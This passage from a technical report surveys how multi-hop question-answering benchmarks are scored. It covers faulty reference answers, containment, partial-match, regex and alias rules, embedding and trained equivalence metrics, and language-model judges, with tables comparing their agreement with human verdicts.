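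Mo and colleagues also report that at 27.3% of the steps, the search had found the annotated passage but the judge could not find the fact. This figure depends heavily on how they count such failures. A criterion based on each step's own search gives 598 of them, or about 9%.

Mo and colleagues trained a classifier to flag steps where the system's passages lacked the necessary fact. The system still correctly answered 38.8% of the 255 questions that had three flagged steps. Some flags were wrong, since the classifier agreed with the judge on only 79.4% of steps, but many of the correct answers probably came from memory or a guess.

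Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, had three language models write out their reasoning for 866 questions from the three datasets, and human annotators checked the results. Of the 2,598 responses, 2,114 had a correct answer. In at least 200 of those, the reasoning contained an unsupported step, addressed a different question or did not lead to the answer given. This doesn't tell us how many answers were lucky, because a model's written steps may not be how it found the answer.

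Conversely, in 87 responses the steps led to the reference answer but the model submitted something else. For example, Qwen3-8B was asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. It correctly wrote that the director of *Moonstruck* was born in 1926 and the director of *Please Give* in 1960, but then answered *Please Give*.

### Faulty questions and reference answers

The datasets' own designers found faults in the reference answers, which this report has so far mostly treated as correct. Yang and colleagues judged two of 100 sampled HotpotQA questions unanswerable. Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues checked 100 training questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and found eight in which the Wikipedia text did not match the Wikidata fact behind the question. With so small a sample, the true rate of such mismatches could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

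These mismatches arise because the program that generated the questions checked only whether a name occurred in the article. Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink. The article's first sentence describes her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation but doesn't say that they were married. A system that relies on the text would decline to answer, while one that assumes the nearest name is the husband's is marked correct.

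In 2026, Chu and colleagues carried out a stricter check before testing their models. Two people independently screened 1,300 questions, and a third settled disagreements. They kept a question only if it was clear, the supplied text supported a single answer, and the reference answer matched that answer. They kept 278 of 300 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA (93%) and 333 of 400 from HotpotQA (83%), but only 255 of 600 from MuSiQue (43%).

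| Main reason for rejection | Questions |
|---|---|
| The text lacks a necessary connection between facts | 165 |
| The question is ambiguous or badly formed | 155 |
| The text lacks a necessary fact | 65 |
| The reference answer is wrong | 34 |
| The text supports several answers or contradicts itself | 15 |

So most of the rejected questions did not have a clearly wrong reference answer. A reader may be able to supply a missing connection from general knowledge, and the reference answer may still be true. The screeners also disagreed about 14% of the MuSiQue questions, so the 43% depends partly on judgement.

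Other checks of MuSiQue give lower figures. One of its designers judged whether 50 questions could be answered from their paragraphs, and agreed with the dataset's label on 45. *ConRAG* reports that 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions (15%) have at least one link that no document supports, compared with 95 of 6,785 (1.4%) for 2WikiMultiHopQA. Even the lower figures for MuSiQue are too high to ignore when two systems differ by only a point or two.

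MuSiQue may have more faults because it joins several single-hop questions into one. If 5% of single-hop questions were faulty, and the faults were independent, about 19% of four-hop questions would contain at least one fault. Trivedi and colleagues knew about this risk and filtered the single-hop questions, but some faults appear only when the questions are combined.

Tao and colleagues list seven defective questions that they removed from a sample of 80. They only examined questions that at most two of nine models had answered correctly, so there may have been more. Four of the seven show different kinds of fault:

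| Question | Reference answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father? | Ahmad Shah Qajar | Mahmoud Mirza is also his father's child, and all nine models gave his name |
| Bancroft's county borders what county? | Haliburton County | It borders several counties |
| What team does the 2017 BBC African Footballer of the Year play for? | Egypt national football team | His club is also correct |
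| When did the Lexus RX 350's body style change? | Sales began worldwide in April 2012 | The reference is a sentence instead of a date, and models answered "March 2012" |

(The table shortens the last two questions.)

### Why better matching doesn't help

When a reference answer is wrong, a system that answers correctly loses a point and a system that repeats the error gains one. Suppose 5 out of 100 reference answers are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95. A system that repeats all five errors and gets three of the other questions wrong scores 97, though it answered only 92 correctly.

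This is more likely when a system has trained on the same dataset. The eight mismatches in 2WikiMultiHopQA came from its training set, so a model trained on it can learn to give a nearby name as the answer even when the text doesn't support it. The model will then score well on test questions with the same fault.

Better matching can't correct faulty reference answers. Even a perfect judge of equivalence would accept "Ahmad Shah Qajar" and reject "Mahmoud Mirza". It would also accept "the Kings" for Buddy Hield's team and reject the name of his current one. A judge that looked up the facts could overrule the reference, but it would have to correctly answer the questions that the dataset's designers got wrong.

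## Looser string rules: containment, partial match, patterns and longer alias lists

Faulty reference answers need correcting by hand, but when the reference is right and only the wording differs, researchers can loosen the string comparison. Every looser rule accepts some of the correct answers that exact match rejects, along with some of the wrong ones.

### Containment match

Containment match, which researchers usually apply after normalisation, accepts "Andrew Wood's former band was Malfunkshun" because the reference answer occurs inside it.

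The containment rule checks whether the prediction mentions the reference, not whether the prediction gives the reference as its answer. If the reference is "Paris", both "Paris, Lyon or Marseille" and "not Paris" are scored as correct, so a system can raise its score by naming more candidates. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), a study of how chat models change their answers when a user disagrees, gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which is scored as correct when the reference is Edward Hopper. For this reason, Tran had a language model read one model's long answers in full, but screened the other models' answers only with a search for negations.

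Some programs compare characters and others compare whole words. A character (substring) comparison finds "no" inside "north", "know" and "not", so if the reference is "no", it accepts "Yes, both are in the north" and "I do not know". This matters for 2WikiMultiHopQA, where nearly a third of the answers are yes or no. SQuAD's normalisation reduces the reference "A" to an empty string, which a program finds inside every prediction.

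Whole-word containment avoids these accidental matches, but it still accepts "There is no information about this" when the reference answer is "no". It can also reject an answer over a harmless difference in ending, such as "Germans" for "German".

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, scored the same outputs by whole-word and substring matching. Their small language model got 35 of 396 multi-hop questions right by whole words and 41 by substrings. When they overwrote part of the model's internal state, which largely broke it, it averaged one correct answer by whole words and four by substrings. Accidental matches add little to a good system's score but can make up most of a bad one's.

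Containment also doesn't help when the prediction is shorter than the reference. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) describes a HotpotQA model that answered "Nashville, Tennessee" when the correct answer was "Nashville". Containment accepts that answer, but it would reject "Nashville" if the reference were "Nashville, Tennessee". *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports a containment score beside exact match because references in HotpotQA and MuSiQue sometimes begin with a preposition that correct responses omit. Containment helps in those cases only if it also accepts a prediction found inside the reference.

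Tran's rule checks for containment in both directions, so it accepts "guilty" when the correct answer is "not guilty", and "1912" when the question asks for a full date.

All of this assumes a short reference answer. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in models that handle images and text, rejects substring matching because its answers include counts, dates, rankings and refusals. A count of "3" also occurs inside "13". *EHRAG* (2026) drops substring matching for a medical dataset whose reference answers contain several statements, since a correct response is unlikely to repeat them all word for word.

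### Token recall

Token recall is the *R* in the F1 formula, used on its own. Like containment, it doesn't penalise extra words, but it gives partial credit and ignores where the words appear. "Kidman, Nicole" has full recall against "Nicole Kidman", although it fails containment. But "The San Francisco Giants beat New York" also has full recall against "New York Giants".

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* found that recall agreed with human verdicts better than any other automatic measure except GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 used as judges. Recall's correlation with the human verdicts was 0.56 or 0.60, depending on the type of correlation. A strict version, which gives a point only if every reference word is present, reached 0.53.

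*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) compared the measures on 171,228 answers to questions about invented facts. As the models received more retrieved text, they wrote longer answers, and exact match and F1 gradually fell while recall held steady. Recall closely tracked the verdicts of a language-model judge. However, the judge was instructed to count any answer containing the reference as correct, which guaranteed some of that agreement.

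Anyone who takes a recall score from a library should try it on an example first. PyTerrier's extension computes recall with ROUGE-1, which compares single words. It uses only the first reference answer, whereas the extension's exact match and F1 take the best score across all of them. The code also passes the prediction where the ROUGE library expects the reference, which swaps recall and precision.

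### Partial match

Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, quote a rule that combines F1 with containment. A prediction *p* partially matches a reference *r* if

$$F_1(p,r) > 0.8 \quad\text{or}\quad \big(F_1(p,r) > 0.6 \ \text{ and one string contains the other}\big)$$

Tang and colleagues added this rule as a more flexible measure alongside exact match on HotpotQA. In one of their examples, the reference is "from 1986 to 2013" and the prediction is "1986 to 2013". All three words of the prediction appear in the four-word reference, so F1 is 6/7, or 0.86, and the prediction meets the first condition. The prediction "movement of the monsoon trough" has an F1 of only 0.67 against the reference "monsoon trough", but it meets the second condition because it contains the reference.

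Another of their examples fails the rule. After normalisation, "Mondelez International, Inc." and "the company Mondelez International" have three words each and share two, so F1 is 0.67, and neither string contains the other.

The F1 threshold limits how many extra words a prediction can have. If a reference of *m* words appears in a prediction of *k* words, F1 is 2*m*/(*m* + *k*), which exceeds 0.6 only when *k* is less than 7*m*/3. A one-word reference therefore allows one extra word, and a two-word reference allows two. This excludes long lists of candidates, but also most full sentences, such as "The country is Sweden" when the reference is "Sweden".

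*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), which uses that example, shows how strongly F1 depends on length. One model's average F1 on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, was 18.7%, 36.1% and 52.9% with three different answering prompts. Mavi and colleagues say that exact match, F1 and partial match work well for answers of fewer than ten tokens. The predictions also need to be short.

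Partial match accepts some wrong answers that exact match would reject. "Guilty" matches "not guilty", and "not Paris" matches "Paris". If the rule accepts any F1 above 0.8, an answer of six or more words can match with one word wrong, so "from 1 May 1912 to 1916" matches "from 1 May 1912 to 1915".

The table applies the rules to the same answers, with containment only in its usual direction. Exact match rejects all seven predictions.

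| Reference | Prediction | Correct? | Substring | Whole word | Token recall | Partial match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunkshun | Andrew Wood's former band was Malfunkshun | yes | accept | accept | 1 | reject |
| Nicole Kidman | Kidman, Nicole | yes | reject | reject | 1 | accept |
| Nashville, Tennessee | Nashville | usually | reject | reject | 0.5 | accept |
| Paris | Paris, Lyon or Marseille | no | accept | accept | 1 | reject |
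| Paris | not Paris | no | accept | accept | 1 | accept |
| no | Yes, both are in the north | no | accept | reject | 0 | reject |
| not guilty | guilty | no | reject | reject | 0.5 | accept |

The paper that introduced partial match tested three systems on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and on the two simpler questions that make up each one. Partial match raised every system's score on the full questions by 13 or 14 points. It also weakened the paper's main finding. By exact match, the systems failed at least one of the simpler questions in 50% to 60% of the cases where they had answered the full question correctly. By partial match, the range was 38% to 49%, because some of the apparent reasoning failures had been differences in wording.

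### Answer patterns

A regular expression, such as those that serve as references for old TREC questions, can cover several wordings at once. For the date July 4, 1960, someone could write

`(July 4(th)?,? |4(th)? July )1960`

where `?` makes the preceding item optional and `|` separates alternatives. This accepts "July 4, 1960", "July 4th 1960" and "4 July 1960". It rejects "1960", so the person who writes the pattern decides how precise an answer must be.

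Patterns can accept correct answers that the other rules miss. Kamalloo and colleagues quote a question about when the Canadian Pacific Railway was started and finished. The reference answer is "between 1881 and 1885", and a correct prediction is "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885". Neither string contains the other, and F1 is 0.55. The pattern `1881.*1885`, in which `.*` stands for any text, matches both.

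It also accepts "in 1881, not 1885". Small mistakes in a pattern can also make it accept wrong answers. If the program looks for the date pattern anywhere in a prediction, it finds "4 July 1960" inside "14 July 1960", unless the pattern requires a word boundary. An unescaped full stop matches any character, so `3.5` matches "315".

On old TREC questions, scoring answers with patterns ranked systems in almost the same order as human judges did, but a person has to write and test the patterns for each question. That is feasible for the 500 questions in TREC 2002, but much less so for the 7,405 in HotpotQA's development set.

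### Longer alias lists

Aliases can come from a database instead. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added every alias listed there. They then applied ordinary exact match to the longer list. For TriviaQA they mainly used the Wikipedia aliases that its makers had already released.

They also used the aliases in training. Their system learned from retrieved passages that contained a reference answer, so the aliases let it learn from passages that used another name for that answer.

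| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| References per question, before and after | 1.7, 13.0 | 1.0, 14.0 | 1.0, 5.6 |
| Exact match, original references | 34.9 | 49.9 | 18.9 |
| Exact match, with aliases | 36.4 | 54.7 | 19.6 |
| Trained with aliases, original references | 35.8 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Trained with aliases, scored with aliases | 37.2 | 55.9 | 18.9 |

Using longer alias lists at scoring time raises scores only slightly outside TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are entities. On Natural Questions, eleven extra reference answers per question added 1.5 points. That fits Kamalloo and colleagues' finding that alternative names made up only 9.3% of the correct answers that exact match rejected.

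Few of the newly accepted answers were wrong. Si and colleagues checked 50 from each dataset and judged 48 correct for Natural Questions, 50 for TriviaQA and 47 for SQuAD. The aliases were less reliable in training. Of 50 added SQuAD training examples, 16 were wrong, which probably explains why SQuAD scores fell. For a question about the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, the reference answer is "the people's club", but the database supplies "Everton F.C." as an alias. Other errors came from the aliases "France" for "Paris" and "III" for "3". The "III" matched a passage about a plant classification called APG III.

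A bad alias such as "III" does little harm under exact match unless a system returns exactly that string. It is more harmful under containment, because any prediction that mentions "III" would get a point.

The choice of database also affects the score. The same TriviaQA model scored 54.1% with Wikipedia aliases and 51.8% with Freebase aliases. Alias lists go out of date, too. Si and colleagues give the example of Sun Life Stadium in Florida. Freebase lists five other names for it, but not Hard Rock Stadium, its name since 2016. *CFMatch* (2024) therefore recommends taking current aliases from Wikipedia, but makes this step optional because it needs extra resources.

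### String accuracy beside a judge

Many recent multi-hop papers report both containment match and the verdict of a language-model judge. *A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Retrieval Failure* followed *LinearRAG* (2025) in reporting both. *ConRAG* does too, but calls containment "Str-Acc". Since both measures score the same outputs, the difference between them gives a rough idea of what containment misses.

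*ConRAG* reran an existing system, LogicRAG, on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and got 54.1% by containment and 62.0% by the judge. The published figures were 54.8% and 62.6%. The gap was nearly eight points both times with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, but only 1.7 points when Gemma 4 31B wrote them.

The next table gives the judge's score minus the containment score, averaged over all the systems in each paper's main results, with the smallest and largest gaps in brackets.

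| Judge minus containment, in points | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (20 results) | +5.5 (−3.8 to +11.5) | −8.2 (−29.5 to +2.4) | +5.9 (+0.1 to +10.6) |
| *ConRAG* (24 results) | +4.3 (−2.4 to +12.4) | −0.2 (−6.8 to +9.0) | +3.3 (−3.6 to +7.1) |
| *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (19 results) | +1.6 (−2.8 to +3.8) | −7.6 (−22.1 to +1.3) | +1.7 (−3.2 to +4.5) |

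The judge's score is usually a few points higher on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but it is usually lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA, sometimes by more than 20 points. The gap varies too much to convert one score into the other by adding a constant.

The most likely reason for the negative gaps is that containment accepts too many wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Half of the dataset's questions are comparisons, and most of these name both candidates or ask for yes or no. If a question compares two films, a long answer that discusses both contains the right title even if it reaches no conclusion. All three papers tested GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 of the dataset's questions without any retrieved text. The model scored 24.3%, 28.6% and 30.3% under the judges, and 26.4%, 29.0% and 49.7% under containment. The 49.7% comes from Du and colleagues, and the model probably wrote longer answers in their set-up.

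The results by question type in *Beyond Retrieval Failure* only partly support this explanation. On comparison questions that also require finding a linking entity, the containment score was 3.6 points higher than the judge's with one search component and 12.4 points higher with another. On ordinary comparison questions, the judge's score was higher with both components.

The same paper also shows that two measures can give similar scores while disagreeing on many answers. The system A-RAG scored 42.0% by containment and 44.9% by the judge on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. Containment accepted 81 answers that the judge rejected. The judge therefore accepted 110 that containment rejected, so the measures disagreed on 191 answers although the scores differ by only 2.9 points. The paper labels the 81 as judge errors. Some probably are, but the 81 would also include any hedge or denial that names the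 reference.

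## Trained equivalence models and language-model judges

If the reference answer is "12 PM", a rule that counts shared words gives "12 noon" and "12 AM" the same score. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the words mean, so researchers have tried using trained models. Some are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, while others are large language models whose providers charge for every answer marked.

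### Embedding similarity

BERT and similar models represent each word of a text by a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. BERTScore pairs each word of the reference answer, *r*ᵢ, with the most similar word of the prediction, *p*ⱼ, and averages these similarities over the |*r*| words of the reference:

$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\ \max_{j}\ \cos(r_i, p_j)$$

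BERTScore compares tokens by the similarity of their contextual embeddings. It calculates recall by matching each token in the reference answer to the most similar token in the prediction, calculates precision by matching in the other direction, and combines the two as in F1. A synonym can therefore earn nearly as much credit as the same word. BERTScore needs no examples of right and wrong answers, but someone has to decide how high the score must be for an answer to count as correct.

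Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS (Precise Evaluations of Diverse Answer Nominee Text for Skinflints)*, tried different cut-offs for BERTScore on 1,688 answers to questions about cause and effect. Most answers scored above 0.75. BERTScore agreed with human verdicts on 77% of the answers with a cut-off of 0.80 and on 73% with a cut-off of 0.95. Token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 agreed on 96%. Typical BERTScore mistakes were accepting "less" for "more" and "Thursday" for "Wednesday", because such words occur in similar sentences and so have similar vectors.

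Semantic Answer Similarity, a 2021 metric by Risch and colleagues, gives both answers to a model together instead of comparing separate vectors. According to Bulian and colleagues, its designers rated about 1,000 pairs of SQuAD answers for similarity. The metric is symmetric and doesn't take the question into account, so it can't treat "secondary school" as a good answer to a question about types of teachers and a poor one to a question about something else. An answer can also be very similar to the correct one and still be wrong, as "15 April 1913" is when the correct answer is "15 April 1912".

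### BEM: a classifier trained on verdicts

Bulian and colleagues trained BERT on human judgments of answers. Their classifier, BEM (short for BERT matching), takes the prediction, the reference answer and the question as input. It outputs the probability that the prediction is equivalent to the reference under their definition. A probability above 0.5 normally counts as a match.

To get realistic mistakes for training, Bulian and colleagues split SQuAD's training questions into five parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other four and had it answer the questions it hadn't seen. Raters then judged the 9,090 predictions that did not match the reference. The team published 23,260 ratings in all, but kept the others, which concern SQuAD's development questions, for tuning and testing.

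BEM agreed with the raters on 89.3% of one system's predictions when given only the two answers. Adding the question raised this to 90.7%, but adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5%. The passage mattered in only 2% or 3% of cases, so including it mostly added irrelevant text to the input.

On the main test set, BEM agreed with the raters on 89.7% of pairs, compared with 76.0% for token F1 and 70.3% for BERTScore. Two raters who judged the same pair agreed 92% of the time, so BEM had little room to improve on this data. BEM's overall scores for three systems were also within 1.4 points of the human scores. BEM depends less than F1 on having several reference answers. With only one per question, the systems' scores fell by about four points under BEM and seven and a half under F1.

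These results are for short answers copied from SQuAD passages. On Li and colleagues' questions about cause and effect, BEM agreed with people on only 58% of answers, whereas exact match wrongly rejected 6%. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues also found that BEM generally accepts answers in which a generative system has added a middle name or a more precise date that the passage doesn't support. This is because BEM was trained only on extracted answers.

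### PEDANTS: rules from trivia competitions

Trivia tournaments also have to decide which answers to accept. Their judges are often volunteers, and players complain if the rulings are inconsistent, so the organisers write detailed rules. Li and colleagues adapted rules from National Academic Quiz Tournaments, the television show *Jeopardy!* and the EfficientQA competition:

1. Accept widely known aliases.
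2. Require exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation.
3. Accept an answer with less detail if it has the essential information.
4. Accept extra detail that contradicts neither the question nor the answer.
5. Don't accept an answer just because it shares many words with the reference.
6. Reject irrelevant or inaccurate descriptions.
7. Accept correct answers that are missing from the list.

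The program PEDANTS first predicts the type of question (such as who, when or how) and which rule applies. A final classifier combines these predictions with token F1, precision, recall and word statistics to label the answer correct or incorrect. All three steps use logistic regression, a simple method that needs very little computing power.

The required overlap can therefore vary. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have an F1 of 0.5. A single F1 cut-off would accept both or reject both, while PEDANTS can accept the name and reject the date.

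PEDANTS was trained on BEM's 9,090 training examples and another 3,989 that GPT-4 mostly wrote and labelled. Li and colleagues annotated 350 of the generated examples by hand. To some extent, PEDANTS therefore imitates GPT-4's marking at a lower cost.

The table shows how often each method agreed with people about three models' answers to HotpotQA questions. The last column gives the time to mark 10,000 answers from all the datasets in the study. Prometheus 2 is an open 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for evaluation.

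| Method | Flan-T5 XL | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | Minutes per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 77.4% | 81.7% | 79.7% | 0.05 |
| Token F1 | 85.9% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 0.05 |
| BERTScore | 84.1% | 70.2% | 76.2% | 5 |
| PEDANTS | 91.2% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 1 |
| Prometheus 2 | 61.2% | 65.2% | 58.7% | 1,123 |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 140 |

PEDANTS came closest to GPT-4 and cost a tiny fraction as much. Prometheus 2 did worse than exact match and even rejected "No." when the reference was "No", so training a model as a judge doesn't guarantee that it can mark short answers.

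PEDANTS was weakest on numbers and dates, where it agreed with people in 75% of cases. The disagreements often arose because it failed to match formats such as "02/2018" and "Feb, 2018". A few extra normalisation rules could probably fix that, but missing knowledge is harder to fix. Li and colleagues collected 504 difficult answers from *Jeopardy!*, half of them correct, including some that the host had rejected and a panel later allowed. In one, the contestant said "endoscope" and the expected answer was "laparoscope". No method, including GPT-4, agreed with the experts on more than half of these answers, and exact match reached 50% only by rejecting all of them.

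### Asking a language model

An LLM judge needs no training data of its own, only a prompt. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, used a short one with five parts:

- an instruction to judge the answer according to the question and the reference answers
- the question
- the reference answers, separated by slashes
- the prediction
- a request to reply only yes or no

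Other prompts add worked examples, the passage or detailed marking rules. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gives human markers rules of this kind. "December" is wrong if the reference is "December 20", but "December 20, in Paris" is right unless the extra information is false, and polite padding doesn't affect the mark. PEDANTS's third rule is more lenient about missing detail, so two careful judges following different rules can mark the same answer differently.

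A judge can also work without a reference answer, but then it has to know the correct answer or find it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured a judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers. Guessing would score 0.5. The same judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background information and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Part of the reference answer's advantage comes from matching text, because a correct answer in this test repeats the reference.

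The reference didn't help the judge assess summaries, which can be good in many different ways. When shown a reference summary, the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was small enough that it might be chance. Short factual questions usually have one right answer, so a reference suits them better.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on general responses without references. The judges' ratings changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale, since most responses look good in isolation. Without a reference, a wrong name or date can look as good to a judge as the right one.

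### EVOUNA: five systems and two datasets

In April 2023, Wang and colleagues collected answers from five systems to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, and marked them all by hand. They published the results as EVOUNA, a dataset for testing evaluators. One of the systems, DPR + FiD, searched Wikipedia and gave short answers in the style of its training data. The others were GPT-3.5, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which searched the web.

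Their string matching used exact match for DPR + FiD and containment match for the other four, whose answers were usually longer. The table gives the Natural Questions scores in percent, with ranks in brackets.

| System | People | String matching | BERTScore | GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9 (1) | 65.4 (1) | 64.8 (5) | 54.1 (5) |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8 (2) | 61.8 (2) | 74.5 (2) | 66.2 (2) |
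| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0 (3) | 57.9 (4) | 71.9 (3) | 63.0 (3) |
| DPR + FiD | 68.9 (4) | 59.2 (3) | 82.5 (1) | 67.3 (1) |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 (5) | 50.7 (5) | 70.9 (4) | 58.8 (4) |

Wang and colleagues concluded that string matching ranked the systems very differently from people. In fact it swapped only third and fourth place, and on TriviaQA it got the whole order right. (Another table in the paper gives different human scores, which put GPT-3.5 third and ChatGPT-3.5 last on Natural Questions. String matching still gets the TriviaQA order right by those scores, but makes more mistakes on Natural Questions.)

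The GPT-3.5 judge did much worse, because it ranked Bing Chat last. Wang and colleagues had already removed Bing Chat's source references and its closing questions, which the judge might have answered instead of marking the response. The judge still correctly marked only 69.5% of Bing Chat's answers, compared with 93.6% of DPR + FiD's short ones. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the extra information and unusual formatting in Bing Chat's answers. String matching correctly marked 82.3% of Bing Chat's answers, and a second human marker 95.5%.

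### The 2025 re-marking study

Ho and colleagues' re-marking study covered DROP and Quoref as well as HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Quoref's questions require working out whom or what a word in the passage refers to. The judges received the question, the reference, the prediction and the passage, along with six marked examples.

To compare the metrics with human verdicts, Ho and colleagues drew 50 questions from each dataset, then discarded 39 of the 200 because the reference answer was wrong. Exact match had an average correlation of 0.22 with the verdicts. F1 had 0.40 with a cut-off of 0.5 and only 0.45 with a cut-off of 0.3. The language-model judges all correlated more strongly, with Qwen 2.5 72B at 0.85, Llama 3.3 70B at 0.75 and Mistral 7B at 0.65.

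Qwen's correlation rose to 0.88 without the marked examples and to 0.91 without the passage. Comparing two short answers is a simple task, so the extra text may have distracted the model more than it helped, as the passage did with BEM.

Only one person marked each answer, though, and discarding questions with wrong references made the judges' task easier than it would be on the full datasets.

### Tests with newer judges

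Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judged EVOUNA's answers again using a current model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They sampled 998 answers and had people label 400 of them. The labellers saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts themselves, so a true answer counted as correct even if the references omitted it.

The table shows each method's average score for wrong answers and how far its average score for correct answers fell below the maximum. For a method that only accepts or rejects answers, these are the false-positive and false-negative rates.

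| Method | Given to wrong answers | Withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Token F1 | 6.9% | 66.6% |
| Containment match | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| PEDANTS | 31.8% | 16.4% |
| Yes/no judge with references | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

BEM and PEDANTS accept far too many wrong answers here, although both did well on the data their designers used. The judge rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects a fifth of the correct ones. The references probably cause most of these rejections. According to the human labels, about 30% of the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually correct, and a judge that follows the references will reject many of them.

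FactForm, Feng and colleagues' own method, deals with this by first writing a short note from Wikipedia, using only the question so that the prediction can't influence what it finds. A judge then fills in a form. A prediction that matches a reference passes unless it contains a serious error. If it matches no reference, the judge checks it against the note, or relies on its own knowledge if there is no useful note. A program turns the completed form into a score.

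This gave credit to many correct answers that were missing from the references. But the plain yes/no judge was more accurate on answers that EVOUNA marks correct. When Feng and colleagues replaced DeepSeek with GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm no longer had a lower average error than the ordinary judges. Looking up facts therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the references are incomplete or out of date.

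Language-model judges and people seem to agree much more when the people also mark against the reference. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two annotators and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 400 short answers with the stored references. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.97 and 0.93 between Gemini and the two annotators, and 0.95 between the annotators themselves.

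These results don't contradict Feng and colleagues'. A good current judge can tell about as well as a person whether an answer matches the reference, but that judgment doesn't establish whether the answer is true.

### How current benchmarks use judges

Many benchmarks now have a judge built into their scoring. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, gives a language model the question, the reference and the prediction, and the model marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third label separates declining to answer from answering wrongly, whereas exact match scores both as zero.

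For the long-context part of their benchmark REALHOP, Tao and colleagues use a script to accept every answer that matches the reference after normalisation, and a judge with a fixed set-up to mark the rest. This saves money, and Ho and colleagues found that scores differed little whether the judge marked all the answers or only those that had failed exact match. But nothing checks the answers the script accepts, so its rare false matches, such as "3.5" for "35", are counted as correct.

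Exact match was still the usual choice a few years ago. Li and colleagues looked at eleven papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering models, and ten used exact match or F1.

### Objections to judges

A judge may accept a long answer that contains the reference along with something false. The judges that Kamalloo and colleagues tested in 2023 often accepted unsourced claims. Feng and colleagues' yes/no judge rarely accepted wrong answers, even though most of the EVOUNA systems write in sentences. But their labellers rejected an answer only for a material error, so both the labellers and the judge might have accepted answers that included a false remark about something else. Evaluators can prompt a judge to reject false additions, but a judge whose only reference is "December 20" cannot check what else the answer says about that day.

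Judges may also prefer answers from their own model, as other researchers have observed in open-ended tasks. There is little sign of this when the judge has a reference answer. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant preference, and neither did the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which marked its own answers and GPT-4o's. Ho and colleagues counted how often a judge accepted its own model's answer when six other judges all rejected it. For three of the four models they tested, this happened in fewer than 1% of answers that had failed exact match. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 5.8%, but a judge that is too lenient with every model would also score highly on this measure.

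The effect of the prompt depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 judge assessed 69.5% of Bing Chat's answers correctly with the original prompt. Its accuracy fell to 55.6% when they told it to give reasons and rose to 80.4% when they had it reason step by step. For Ho and colleagues' Qwen judge, five prompts gave correlations between 0.85 and 0.91. Newer models seem steadier, but changing the model can still matter. Under Feng and colleagues' ordinary judging prompts, GPT-6.1 Terra gave no verdict on 8% to 13% of the answers, compared with about 0.5% for DeepSeek. Leaving such answers out could distort a comparison, because in earlier tests between 79% and 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct.

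#### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A more serious problem is that a judge may rely on its own knowledge instead of the reference. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal, although the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, they might change "Gianluigi Buffon" to the name of someone who isn't a footballer. They then showed the judge one prediction that agreed with the new reference and one that agreed with the old. A judge that follows its instructions should accept the first and reject the second. A judge that guesses will be right half the time.

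The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the new reference was a random answer of the same kind.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
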